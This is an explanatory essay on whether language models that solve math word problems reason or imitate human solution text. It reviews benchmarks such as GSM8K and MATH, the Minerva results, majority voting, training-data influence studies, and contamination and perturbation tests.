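# Are language models that solve math word problems reasoning, or imitating human solution text?

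## What would it mean for a model to imitate solutions instead of reasoning?

A math word problem briefly describes a situation with numbers in it and asks a question that arithmetic or algebra can answer. Computer scientists have tried to make programs solve such problems since the 1960s. *Foundation of Intelligence*, a review by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), traces the attempts from hand-written rules and templates, through neural networks that output an equation, to large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to continue any text they receive. The leading models now write out solutions to school problems in ordinary sentences and usually get them right.

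People disagree about how language models solve math word problems. One view is that the models reason their way to the answer. The other is that they have trained on many human solutions and write what a person solving the problem would probably have written. If so, they should fail where nobody has written solutions to learn from. The two views are hard to tell apart, partly because "imitation" can mean several things and "reasoning" has no agreed meaning.

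### How a language model learns from a worked solution

In an example problem from Huang and colleagues, Weng babysits for $12 an hour, and yesterday she worked 50 minutes. How much did she earn? A worked solution is a problem together with the written steps that lead to its answer. The steps for this problem might be "An hour has 60 minutes, so Weng earns 12/60 = $0.20 a minute. For 50 minutes, she earns 0.20 × 50 = $10."

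A language model receives this text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and symbols. Call them x_1, x_2 and so on. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Next-token prediction is training that gives high probability to each token that actually came next, and it does so by reducing a quantity called the loss:

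loss = − Σ log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t−1})

Suppose the text so far ends with "12/60 =" and the next part is "0.20", which we'll treat as a single token. That token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss a little, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Nobody has to label the text because, as the introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) points out, every word already comes with the words before it.

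No term in the sum measures whether a solution is correct. Training on a wrong solution raises its probability just as training on a right one does, and the word "so" counts as much as the final "10". Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, conclude that the objective favours local coherence over valid derivations. They print a sample solution to a problem about two daughters planting flowers. It correctly finds 10 flowers in all, divides by two to get 5 each, and then gives the final answer as 6. Their conclusion is a little hasty, because by the chain rule of probability, the sum above equals minus the log-probability of the entire text. A model that minimised it perfectly would therefore produce solutions as internally consistent as human ones. Since people rarely derive 5 and then write 6, the flower sample is better evidence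 that a model fell short of its training objective than that the objective is flawed.

A model with only this training is called a base model. To get a solution from it, a user supplies the problem, and the program samples by drawing a token from the predicted probabilities, appending it, and repeating until it draws an end marker. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, and at higher temperatures repeated attempts at the same problem can differ. Researchers who allow several attempts often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

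A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before its final answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its own earlier steps, so once it has written "0.20 a minute", it can use that figure when it multiplies by 50.

### The two benchmarks

The dispute took shape around two collections of worked solutions, both from 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one of them, GSM8K, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It holds about 8,500 grade-school problems much like the one about Weng, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Paid contractors wrote the problems and solutions. The team told them to explain their work in their own style and not to reuse templates, and it computed similarity scores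 between problems to catch those who did. Some contractors started from seed questions generated by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, so the set is not purely human in origin. Other workers then re-solved every problem, and the team repaired or dropped the ones with conflicting answers. The team estimates that under 2% of the problems still contain serious errors.

Cobbe and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 models on these solutions, which means they continued training on the smaller set with the same loss. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when the team trained it to give only the answer.

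*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME. The problems cover seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, and 7,500 of them are for training. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. Every problem has a full solution and a final answer in a fixed format, so a program can mark it. The team also gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, missing the other two only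 through arithmetic slips.

Models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Training on the solutions helped somewhat, but writing out steps before the answer lowered their scores, the reverse of what Cobbe and colleagues found on the easier problems. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, but Google's Minerva overturned that forecast the next year after further training on mathematical text. Although those scores are out of date, the datasets still matter to the argument because each one supplies thousands of examples of the same kind of text that models must produce on its test.

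### Three senses of imitation

In this debate, a model imitates when it produces the solution text that a human would be likely to write. It could do that in at least three ways.

A model could copy a solution from memory if the training text included the problem about Weng. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call this memorisation and note that it typically works only if the wording of the problem has changed little. If Weng's wage were raised to $18, a model that merely copies would still answer $10. Copying is why researchers worry about contamination, the presence of test problems or near copies in the training data.

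A model could imitate solutions by reusing their method on a new problem. For example, dividing an hourly wage by 60 and multiplying by the minutes worked gives $10.50 for 35 minutes at $18 an hour, even if no one has ever written down that calculation. In a thought experiment, Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason to solve the fourth. After 10,000 of them, it may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory. The sceptical paper *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly compares a model to a student who has seen many example solutions and matches a new problem to their format.

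A model could also imitate by matching the whole distribution of human solution texts, including the methods people choose, how often they choose each, their phrasing, the order of their steps and their mistakes. For example, in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) took ten mathematical rules and short proofs, each a chain of equal expressions. They shuffled the expressions into every possible order and measured the probability that four models assigned to each version. In nine of the ten cases, the models clearly favoured the order that mathematicians use, although the other orders are logically equivalent.

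The training loss directly measures how closely a model matches the distribution of human text, and imitation in this sense does not exclude reasoning. On a problem that nobody has posed before, the text a competent person would write contains the right number, and a model can give that number high probability only if it has some way to find it. A model that imitated good solvers perfectly would therefore be a good solver. Much of the disagreement seems to come from switching between senses of "imitation". A base model learns to match human text almost by definition, but it takes further evidence to show that it does so by copying or by reusing recipes.

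### Lithner's distinction

Teachers faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. Johan Lithner, a Swedish researcher in mathematics education, defines reasoning broadly as the line of thought someone adopts to reach conclusions when solving a task, whether or not the logic is sound. *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning* (Lithner, 2012) divides reasoning into two kinds. Imitative reasoning is either memorised, when the pupil recalls and writes down a complete answer, or algorithmic, when the pupil recalls a procedure and applies it to the data. Creative reasoning has to meet three conditions. The pupil produces a line of argument that is new to them, or rebuilds a forgotten one; arguments support the choice of method or explain why it worked; and those arguments rest on the relevant mathematical properties. A pupil who judges 9/15 larger than 2/3 because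 9 and 15 are the bigger numbers has relied on a surface property instead of comparing the quotients.

One of Lithner's tasks shows how little separates imitation from reasoning. Pupils are told that a row of four squares made from matches takes 13 matches, and are asked how many a row of six takes. Pupils given the formula y = 3x + 1 can put in 6 and get 19, while those without it have to notice that each further square needs three more matches. Both methods give 19, so the answer alone doesn't show which one a pupil used.

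Memorised reasoning corresponds to copying, and algorithmic reasoning to the reuse of a method. Distribution matching has no counterpart in Lithner's scheme, since it describes the aim of training and not how the solver reaches an answer. Whether a problem is new depends on the solver. Counting the outfits from three pairs of trousers and four shirts may be a real problem in grade 3 and a routine one in grade 7. For a model, it depends on the training text, which outsiders can seldom inspect. Most school mathematics can also be done by imitation. *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning* (Lithner, 2017) cites a study of textbooks from twelve countries in which pupils could solve 79% of the tasks by imitating a given procedure, while only 9% required them to construct a method. A high score on ordinary school problems therefore cannot show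 whether a model, or a child, can do more than imitate given procedures.

### A meaning of reasoning that experiments can test

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews definitions of "reasoning" in the language model literature and concludes that the word has no clear meaning there. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, require causal understanding and the manipulation of abstract symbols, among other things, which an experimenter cannot observe directly. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more procedurally, as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what earlier steps found.

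Experiments can test for two properties. The first is that the steps cause the answer. To test for it, a researcher can change "0.20 a minute" to "0.30 a minute" in a half-finished solution and let the model continue. If the model then writes $15, the answer depended on the step. If it still writes $10, either the answer did not depend on the step or the model silently corrected the error, and the test has to rule out the second possibility.

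The other property is that the method still works when the surface of the problem changes, or when the solver must combine known methods in a new way. Boguraev and colleagues point out that "5 + x = 7", "What is 5 less than 7?" and a story about frogs leaving a log can all be solved by computing 7 − 5. They also describe children who learn to add up all the numbers whenever a problem contains the words "in total", a habit that works until the wording changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats insensitivity to surface changes as a critical attribute of robust reasoning. A perturbation test measures whether accuracy holds when a known problem is changed.

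Changing the names and numbers in a problem reveals whether a model is copying a solution, but a model that reuses a familiar method can still answer easily. Detecting this reuse requires a problem that no single familiar method can solve. Suppose Weng's pay rate rises after the first half-hour, and the question is how many evenings she must work to buy a bicycle that gets cheaper every week. The combination may be unfamiliar even though each part is routine.

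Errors alone are weak evidence of imitation, since the Olympiad medallist who missed two problems out of twenty was presumably reasoning. Some sensitivity to wording is not a defect either, because wording carries information that human readers also use, as Boguraev and colleagues stress. These tests also don't measure whether a model understands the problems. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that some reasoning can rest purely on imitating the principles of reasoning, and that understanding is useful but not required. A model that reasons this way could pass both tests on many problems, and it would then count as reasoning in the sense that matters for predicting where it fails.

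### The argument from imitation

With these meanings in hand, the case for the sceptical view comes to four claims.

1. Training rewards a model for text that people would be likely to write.
2. Solution text for school and competition problems is plentiful.
3. Success on such problems is therefore success at imitation.
4. Where no such text exists, the model should fail.

Shao and Cheng defend a similar view. They compare next-token prediction to behavioural cloning, in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it, and they infer that the solutions in the training data limit what chain of thought can achieve. They say a model could add three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying steps it has seen, but would probably fail in a radically unfamiliar system of symbols. They ran no experiment, and they label their table comparing true reasoning with imitation as hypothetical.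 Their argument therefore depends on evidence from other work, and each premise can be tested with a different kind of evidence.

The first premise is true of a base model by construction, if "people" is read loosely enough to include language models. *TinyGSM* (2023) trained small models on problems and solutions that another language model had written. The premise would not apply to present systems if their ability came from training that does not reward similarity to existing text. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes its own attempts and a checker determines which ones become more likely.

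Solution text is certainly plentiful. Alongside MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues published more than 100,000 Khan Academy exercises with full solutions and about 5 million computer-generated problems, some of them with steps. Solutions are scarcer for harder problems. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) collected 14,223 solutions to 6,469 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, about two per problem, and found fewer for olympiad problems than for those of middling difficulty. Evidence against the second premise would be a model that solves problems when neither their solutions nor close relatives of them appear in its training text. This is difficult to establish because, although it is fairly easy to search that text for a copied problem, it is hard to search for a copied method.

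Premise 3 is weak because it follows from the first two only if imitating well rules out reasoning. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) observes that almost any task can be framed as next-word prediction. For example, a model has to summarise to predict what follows "In summary". By the same logic, predicting what follows an equals sign may require doing the calculation. Evidence against the premise would include answers that change when someone edits the steps, accuracy that holds on altered problems, and signs inside the model that it computes the intermediate quantities.

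The fourth claim makes the boldest prediction, and it has some support from David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning. They wrote that what machines can extract from human data in mathematics "is rapidly approaching a limit", as Crouse (2025) reported in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, and proposed that machines learn from their own experience. But the claim is also the easiest to protect from refutation. *Embers of Autoregression* notes that Internet text covers all but very few kinds of input, so a defender can answer almost any success by saying that the training text must have contained something similar. To make the claim worth testing, a defender has to specify beforehand which text is missing, such as solutions of a certain length, solutions that combine two particular skills, or solutions that use the required method. The strongest evidence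 against the claim would be a correct solution, confirmed by a proof assistant or by specialists, to a problem that no person had solved. Even then, someone would have to check the method, because an open problem can be solvable with a familiar technique that nobody had thought to try on it.

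## Why does training on human-written solutions work so well?

Minerva, which Google researchers presented in 2022, is a good case for studying how much mathematics a model can learn from human text, because they trained it only to predict the next token. It scored far higher than earlier models on competition problems, and the researchers also tried to find out whether it had memorised those problems.

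Training a model to predict worked solutions can teach it to solve problems because many tokens in those solutions are the results of calculations. The model is trained on "12/60 =", "18/60 =", "45/60 =" and many similar expressions. It could store each result separately, but a general method for division would lower the loss on all of them. A general method for choosing which steps to take would also lower the loss across many problems. Training is not guaranteed to find such methods, and a partly correct rule also lowers the loss.

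In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested the largest Minerva model on adding pairs of 10-digit numbers, and it got over 80% right. About 8 × 10^19 such pairs exist, so the model can have seen only a minute fraction of them and must have learned some procedure for adding. The procedure was unreliable, though, and accuracy fell to a little over 20% on 18-digit numbers.

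### From trained verifiers to prompts

After finetuning GPT-3 on the GSM8K solutions, Cobbe and colleagues added a verifier, in their case a second trained model. *V-STaR* (2024) describes how they trained and used the verifier. They sampled many solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On a test problem, the first model wrote many candidate solutions and the program kept the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. The labels provided a signal about whether a solution is right, which the next-token loss lacks. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster with more training data when they used a verifier than when they only finetuned.

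In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used neither finetuning nor a verifier. They put eight solved problems before each new one and let the model continue the text. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt would include only the answer, 11, while theirs included the steps before it: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. With these prompts, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K more than doubled. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat the finetuned GPT-3 with its verifier.

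Eight examples in a prompt are far too few to teach a model arithmetic. They mainly change which text is likely to come next, so that the model continues with a step-by-step solution instead of a bare number. The model must already have been able to write correct steps, and that ability depended on its size. Models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did with ordinary prompts.

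Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps mattered. In one variation, the model wrote dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. In another, it gave the answer before the reasoning. Both versions scored about the same as ordinary prompting, so the benefit depended on writing steps with content before the answer. The style of the steps mattered much less. Three people each wrote solutions for the examples, and all three sets beat ordinary prompting by a wide margin, as did examples drawn at random from GSM8K.

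### Training and prompting Minerva

Minerva combined this kind of prompt with training on much more mathematical text. Lewkowycz and colleagues started from PaLM in three sizes and continued next-token training on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text, nearly all from scientific preprints and web pages containing mathematics. Their cleaning program kept the formulas intact, so the training text included equations alongside the sentences that explained them. The researchers did not deliberately train on MATH or GSM8K.

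The prompt for MATH consisted of four solved problems from the dataset's training portion. In one, the task is to find how many times Terrell must lift two 15-pound weights to match the total he lifts with two 20-pound weights. Each solution ends by stating the final answer in the same wording, followed by "I hope it is correct." After four such examples, a model is likely to continue a fifth problem with a solution that ends the same way. A program then extracts the final answer and compares it with the official one, allowing for different ways of writing the same quantity.

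The model either wrote one solution, taking the most likely token each time, or wrote many at a temperature of 0.6. From these many solutions, the program took the most common final answer. The researchers used 64 solutions per problem on MATH and 40 on GSM8K for the largest model, and more for the smaller models.

| Parameters | Test | PaLM, one solution | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
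| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | MATH | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | MATH | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| 8 billion | GSM8K | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| 62 billion | GSM8K | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| 540 billion | GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

In 2021, when no model had reached 7% on MATH, a group of forecasters predicted 52% for 2025. Minerva scored within two points of that about three years early.

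The technical text helped the largest model much more on MATH than on GSM8K, perhaps because general text already contains most of what grade-school problems require. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the largest model trained on only 26 billion technical tokens, while the middle one trained on 109 billion.

Marking only the final answer slightly overstates the quality of the solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked the middle-sized model's solutions to 100 MATH problems by hand and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning. The share was 30% at the hardest of the five difficulty levels.

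The researchers also finetuned the two smallest models on the MATH training problems, expecting a further gain. PaLM's accuracy rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, but Minerva, which started at 14.1%, reached at most 13.4%. They concluded that extra worked solutions help less once a model has trained on better and more varied text. PaLM's accuracy on the test problems kept improving even as its loss on the test solutions got worse, which means it was getting worse at predicting what people had written. The accuracies are tiny, but this counts against treating success on these problems as the same thing as matching the distribution of human solutions.

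### Why a majority vote helps

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the majority vote that Minerva used. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its samples and gives its most common wrong answer in 10%. Of 64 samples, about 26 will give the right answer and about 6 the most common wrong one. The difference averages 19, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the right answer wins the vote more than 99% of the time, even though most of the samples are wrong.

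Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose each sample has a 45% chance of giving the same wrong answer, because of a misreading of the problem, and a 30% chance of being right. A vote over 64 samples then returns the right answer less than 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample, and adding samples makes this worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples, which may be true of the average over a benchmark but can't be true of problems like this one. Voting is also useless for proofs, which have no short final answer to count.

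The method bears on the question of imitation because the winning answer need not come from the most likely text. The probability that a model gives to an answer is the sum over every solution that leads to it:

P(answer) = Σ P(solution), over all solutions that end in that answer

The probability of a right answer may be spread over dozens of differently worded solutions, none of them very likely alone. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested two ways of choosing among samples on MATH with the middle-sized model: taking the most probable sample, and majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. Single samples were right 21.8% of the time. Taking the most probable sample raised this only to 23.8%, while majority voting reached 42.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to the most-probable-sample method, which favours short solutions because every additional token lowers a text's probability.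 Even so, the probability the model assigned to a solution was a poor guide to whether it was right.

The gains from voting level off. With 64 samples on MATH, or 16 on GSM8K, the models reached 97% of the accuracy that many more samples would give. Pass@k kept rising because it counts a problem as solved if even one of the k attempts is correct. At 256 samples, the middle-sized model's pass@k on MATH was 84.5%, or somewhere above 68% once the researchers discounted right answers with wrong reasoning.

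### Did Minerva memorise the problems?

Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for memorisation on MATH in three ways, each time with the middle-sized model. They first searched the training text for copies of the problems. They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the votes agreed most, which they expected were the most likely to have been in the training text, and scored their overlap with every 500-character chunk of the mathematical web pages. Then they read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. The search did not cover the preprints or PaLM's original training text, which could still contain copies.

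Next, they altered twenty problems that the model had solved, changing the wording slightly or replacing the numbers. The model was about as accurate on the altered versions as on the originals, with no clear advantage for the originals. Twenty problems is a small sample, and much larger perturbation tests have followed. But because the researchers had picked problems the model got right, chance alone should have favoured the originals a little.

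Finally, the researchers compared the model's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one correct sample closely matched the reference text, usually where the solution was short. When they removed samples that resembled the reference and repeated the vote, accuracy held up well, even with a fairly low similarity cutoff. One problem asks for the speed of a particle whose position at time t is (3 sin t/4, 3 cos t/4). In the official solution, the path is a circle of radius 3 and one lap takes 8π, so the speed is 6π/8π = 3/4. Minerva instead differentiated the position to get the velocity and computed its length, which also gives 3/4. The researchers acknowledge that the model might still have learned that solution from someone else's page, which the comparison can't rule out.

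The Polish national mathematics exam adds some indirect evidence. The largest model scored 65% on it, and the national average in 2021 was 57%. The paper's sample question comes from the May 2022 exam, and the team had collected its web pages in January, so those pages can't have included solutions to that question. None of these results rules out the reuse of familiar methods. The researchers observed that memorised facts, such as square root values and trigonometric identities, were crucial to many of the solutions.

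### Tracing answers to training documents

If the models weren't copying solutions, some other property of the training text must have mattered. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find the particular documents that had made a model's answers more likely. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see what changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. They used influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining:

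influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a document and f for the log-probability the model assigns to a particular answer. The last term describes how the loss on the document changes with the parameters, which determines the direction that training on it would move them. H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, corrects for how much the rest of the training text limits that movement. The first term converts the movement into a change in f. An influence of 1 means the document raised the log-probability of the answer by about 1.

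Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope between two points, or solving a linear equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

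For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions but to only two of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they contained no answers to the mathematical questions. The sample did include documents with the results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents ranked low. For slope questions, the influential documents often explained the method, as an equation or a short program that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1). On the larger model, each of the 20 slope questions had at least one such document in its top 100, and on the smaller model, 16 did. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed.

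These findings are strong evidence against copying, at least for easy problems, and suggest that the models reused methods. The researchers chose tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate, so the results describe procedures the models had already mastered. They concede that their sample might have missed rare documents with a strong influence, but consider this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant and many available answers had so little effect. The influence scores are also estimates that depend on several approximations.

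*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) changed the training text instead of estimating its effects. It trained a model with about 1 billion parameters after replacing 0.09% of the training data with computer-generated school problems, each needing at most 10 operations. The model could also solve problems that needed more, and in one example with 11 operations it wrote out exactly the necessary steps. This is a modest extension, but the model had seen no solutions of that length to such problems. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that training first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular algorithmic reasoning skills.

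### Common numbers and rare ones

A model that had fully learned a procedure should apply it equally well to any numbers of the same size. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, was much more accurate on numbers that appeared more often in its training text. They compared its accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth, though even those had appeared millions of times. With two examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, but the gap between the two groups was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it got 88.2% right overall, and the gap was 16.8 points.

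The researchers make no causal claim, and frequency may not fully explain the effect. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are common in text, but they are also easy to multiply. The effect also nearly disappeared for a very simple procedure. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, and with eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J did this almost perfectly for both common and rare numbers.

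Razeghi and colleagues asked models for an immediate answer, while the models that Ruis and colleagues studied wrote out their steps. The two findings are compatible if a model learns a general method but calculates less reliably when the numbers are unfamiliar. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found no significant correspondence on GSM8K between models' probabilities and the frequencies of short phrases in their training text, which is consistent with models learning a general method.

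*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that familiar phrases still cause errors within written steps. The study used co-occurrence counts from the training text to estimate how far each token in a chain of thought came from memorised patterns, and whether those patterns were local or spanned a longer stretch of the text. Local patterns were often the main source of errors and accounted for up to 67% of wrong tokens. The models relied more on memorisation when the problems were complex or unusual.

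Newer models compensate for weak arithmetic by writing more. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without long reasoning did very poorly on multiplication and division. Those that could write at length did much better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

Many models now match or beat Minerva's scores. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best result by the start of 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. Recent models have largely saturated GSM8K as well. Vals AI, which publishes comparisons of language models, has archived its MATH leaderboard, where the best models solve over 90% of the problems. Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters scores 44.4% there, compared with 33.6%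 for the largest Minerva model with one solution per problem, although the test conditions may differ.

Vals AI asks whether models were trained on the test problems, which have been public for years. Lewkowycz and colleagues could search their own training text for copies. Outsiders can't do that for most current models, so they have to test for memorisation by altering the problems.

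## Do models still get the answer when a familiar problem is changed?

Lewkowycz and colleagues altered only twenty problems when they checked Minerva for memorisation. Later researchers changed the names and numbers in thousands of problems, which can expose copying but not the reuse of a familiar method. To test for such reuse, they also made other changes, such as adding irrelevant sentences or altering a condition so that the usual method fails.

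### Solvers that could do without the question

Before large language models, researchers trained much smaller networks on a few thousand word problems at most, and the networks answered with an equation such as 8 − 3. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) tested three of these networks. The best one got 88.7% on a standard collection called MAWPS and 82.2% on another called ASDiv-A. The researchers then deleted the question from every test problem, leaving only the story, and the same network still got 77.7% and 64.4%.

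A solver with no information about word order scored 77.9% on MAWPS, and it usually relied on a single word in the problem. When a problem said that John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, the solver correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the problem said that he delivered 3 letters at every house and 24 in all, and asked how many houses he visited, the solver relied on "every" again and wrongly multiplied 3 by 24.

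To catch such shortcuts, Patel and colleagues wrote SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems made by altering 100 existing ones. In their example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The original question is how many pens Jack has now. Altered versions ask about Mary's pens, make Mary the giver, or mention the gift before the starting numbers. None of the problems needs more than two operations, yet the best solver answered only 43.8% correctly. It did comparatively well on one kind of alteration, which the researchers attribute to those problems looking almost exactly like ones in its training data.

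Contamination can't explain these results, because the researchers controlled the training data and tested the solvers on other problems. The solvers had learned cues that work on most school problems. They were far weaker than today's models and didn't write out their steps, so SVAMP is now mainly of historical interest. But it showed that a solver can score well on a benchmark while barely using the question.

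### New problems of the same kind

Language models train on so much text that their developers can't easily rule out that it includes the test problems. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set of problems that matches GSM8K in style and complexity, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size. The gap also tended to be larger for models that gave the GSM8K problems a higher probability. The squared rank correlation was a moderate 0.36, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that some models had partly memorised GSM8K.

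Newly written problems are a good test for contamination, since a model trained before they were written can't have been trained on their solutions. They also limit how much of a model's score contamination can explain. A model that scores 80% on the old problems and 72% on the new ones got most of its original answers in a way that also works on new problems. But GSM1k can't detect reliance on familiar methods, because its problems call for the same methods as the old ones.

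### New names and numbers

Researchers can also make new problems by turning old ones into templates. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K test questions with variables. They added conditions to keep each problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions each. They tested 25 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

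Scores varied noticeably between the sets, with a gap between best and worst of over 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small open models. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy was higher on the original questions than the average on the variants, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match each question to similar ones in their training data instead of reasoning formally.

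The variation between sets is weak evidence for this. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each question. On sets of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points. The difference would be smaller if some questions were much easier than others, but chance can produce gaps of 12 or 15 points. These gaps do show that the model is inconsistent, because a model that always solved or always failed each template would get the same score on every set. But occasional random slips could cause that inconsistency whatever method the model was using.

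It seems more persuasive that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on the variants. If each model were equally likely to do better on either set, a split this uneven would be very rare. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to contain slightly easier numbers than the variants, nearly every model would do better on them without having memorised anything. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing numbers from ranges close to the original ones.

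Counting logical errors separately from other errors helps to distinguish contamination from weak arithmetic. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) did this in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models: Assessing Logical and Arithmetic Errors across Wide Numerical Ranges*, after changing the numbers in GSM8K problems at several levels. At the first level, Gemma 2 2B made logical errors on 6% more of the problems than it did on the originals, which could be a sign of contamination. The difference was about 1% for GPT-4o, and two other small models made slightly fewer logical errors on the changed problems. As the numbers grew larger, the models they tested made steadily more of the other errors, which were mostly wrong calculations. A fall in accuracy after the numbers are changed can therefore come from poor arithmetic in a logically correct solution, which fits the finding of Razeghi and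 colleagues that GPT-J calculated less reliably with rarer numbers.

The drops persisted as of June 2026, at least in open models. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write a formula for each problem, choose new numbers and edit the text, while a program computed the new answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, so the answer is 36. The researchers avoided large numbers and used only problems that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters, had solved in their original form.

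On the 732 altered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Gemma4 74.2%. Barker and colleagues report these as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points, which assumes that all three models had solved every original. But DeepSeek-R1 had solved only 83.0% of the full set of originals and Gemma4 81.4%, so measured against those scores they lost 2 and 7 points. Their true losses are probably somewhat larger, because the altered problems were based on ones GPT-OSS could solve, which were presumably easier than average. The 12-point drop for GPT-OSS may also be too high, because a model that solved a problem partly by luck can fail on another of the same difficulty.

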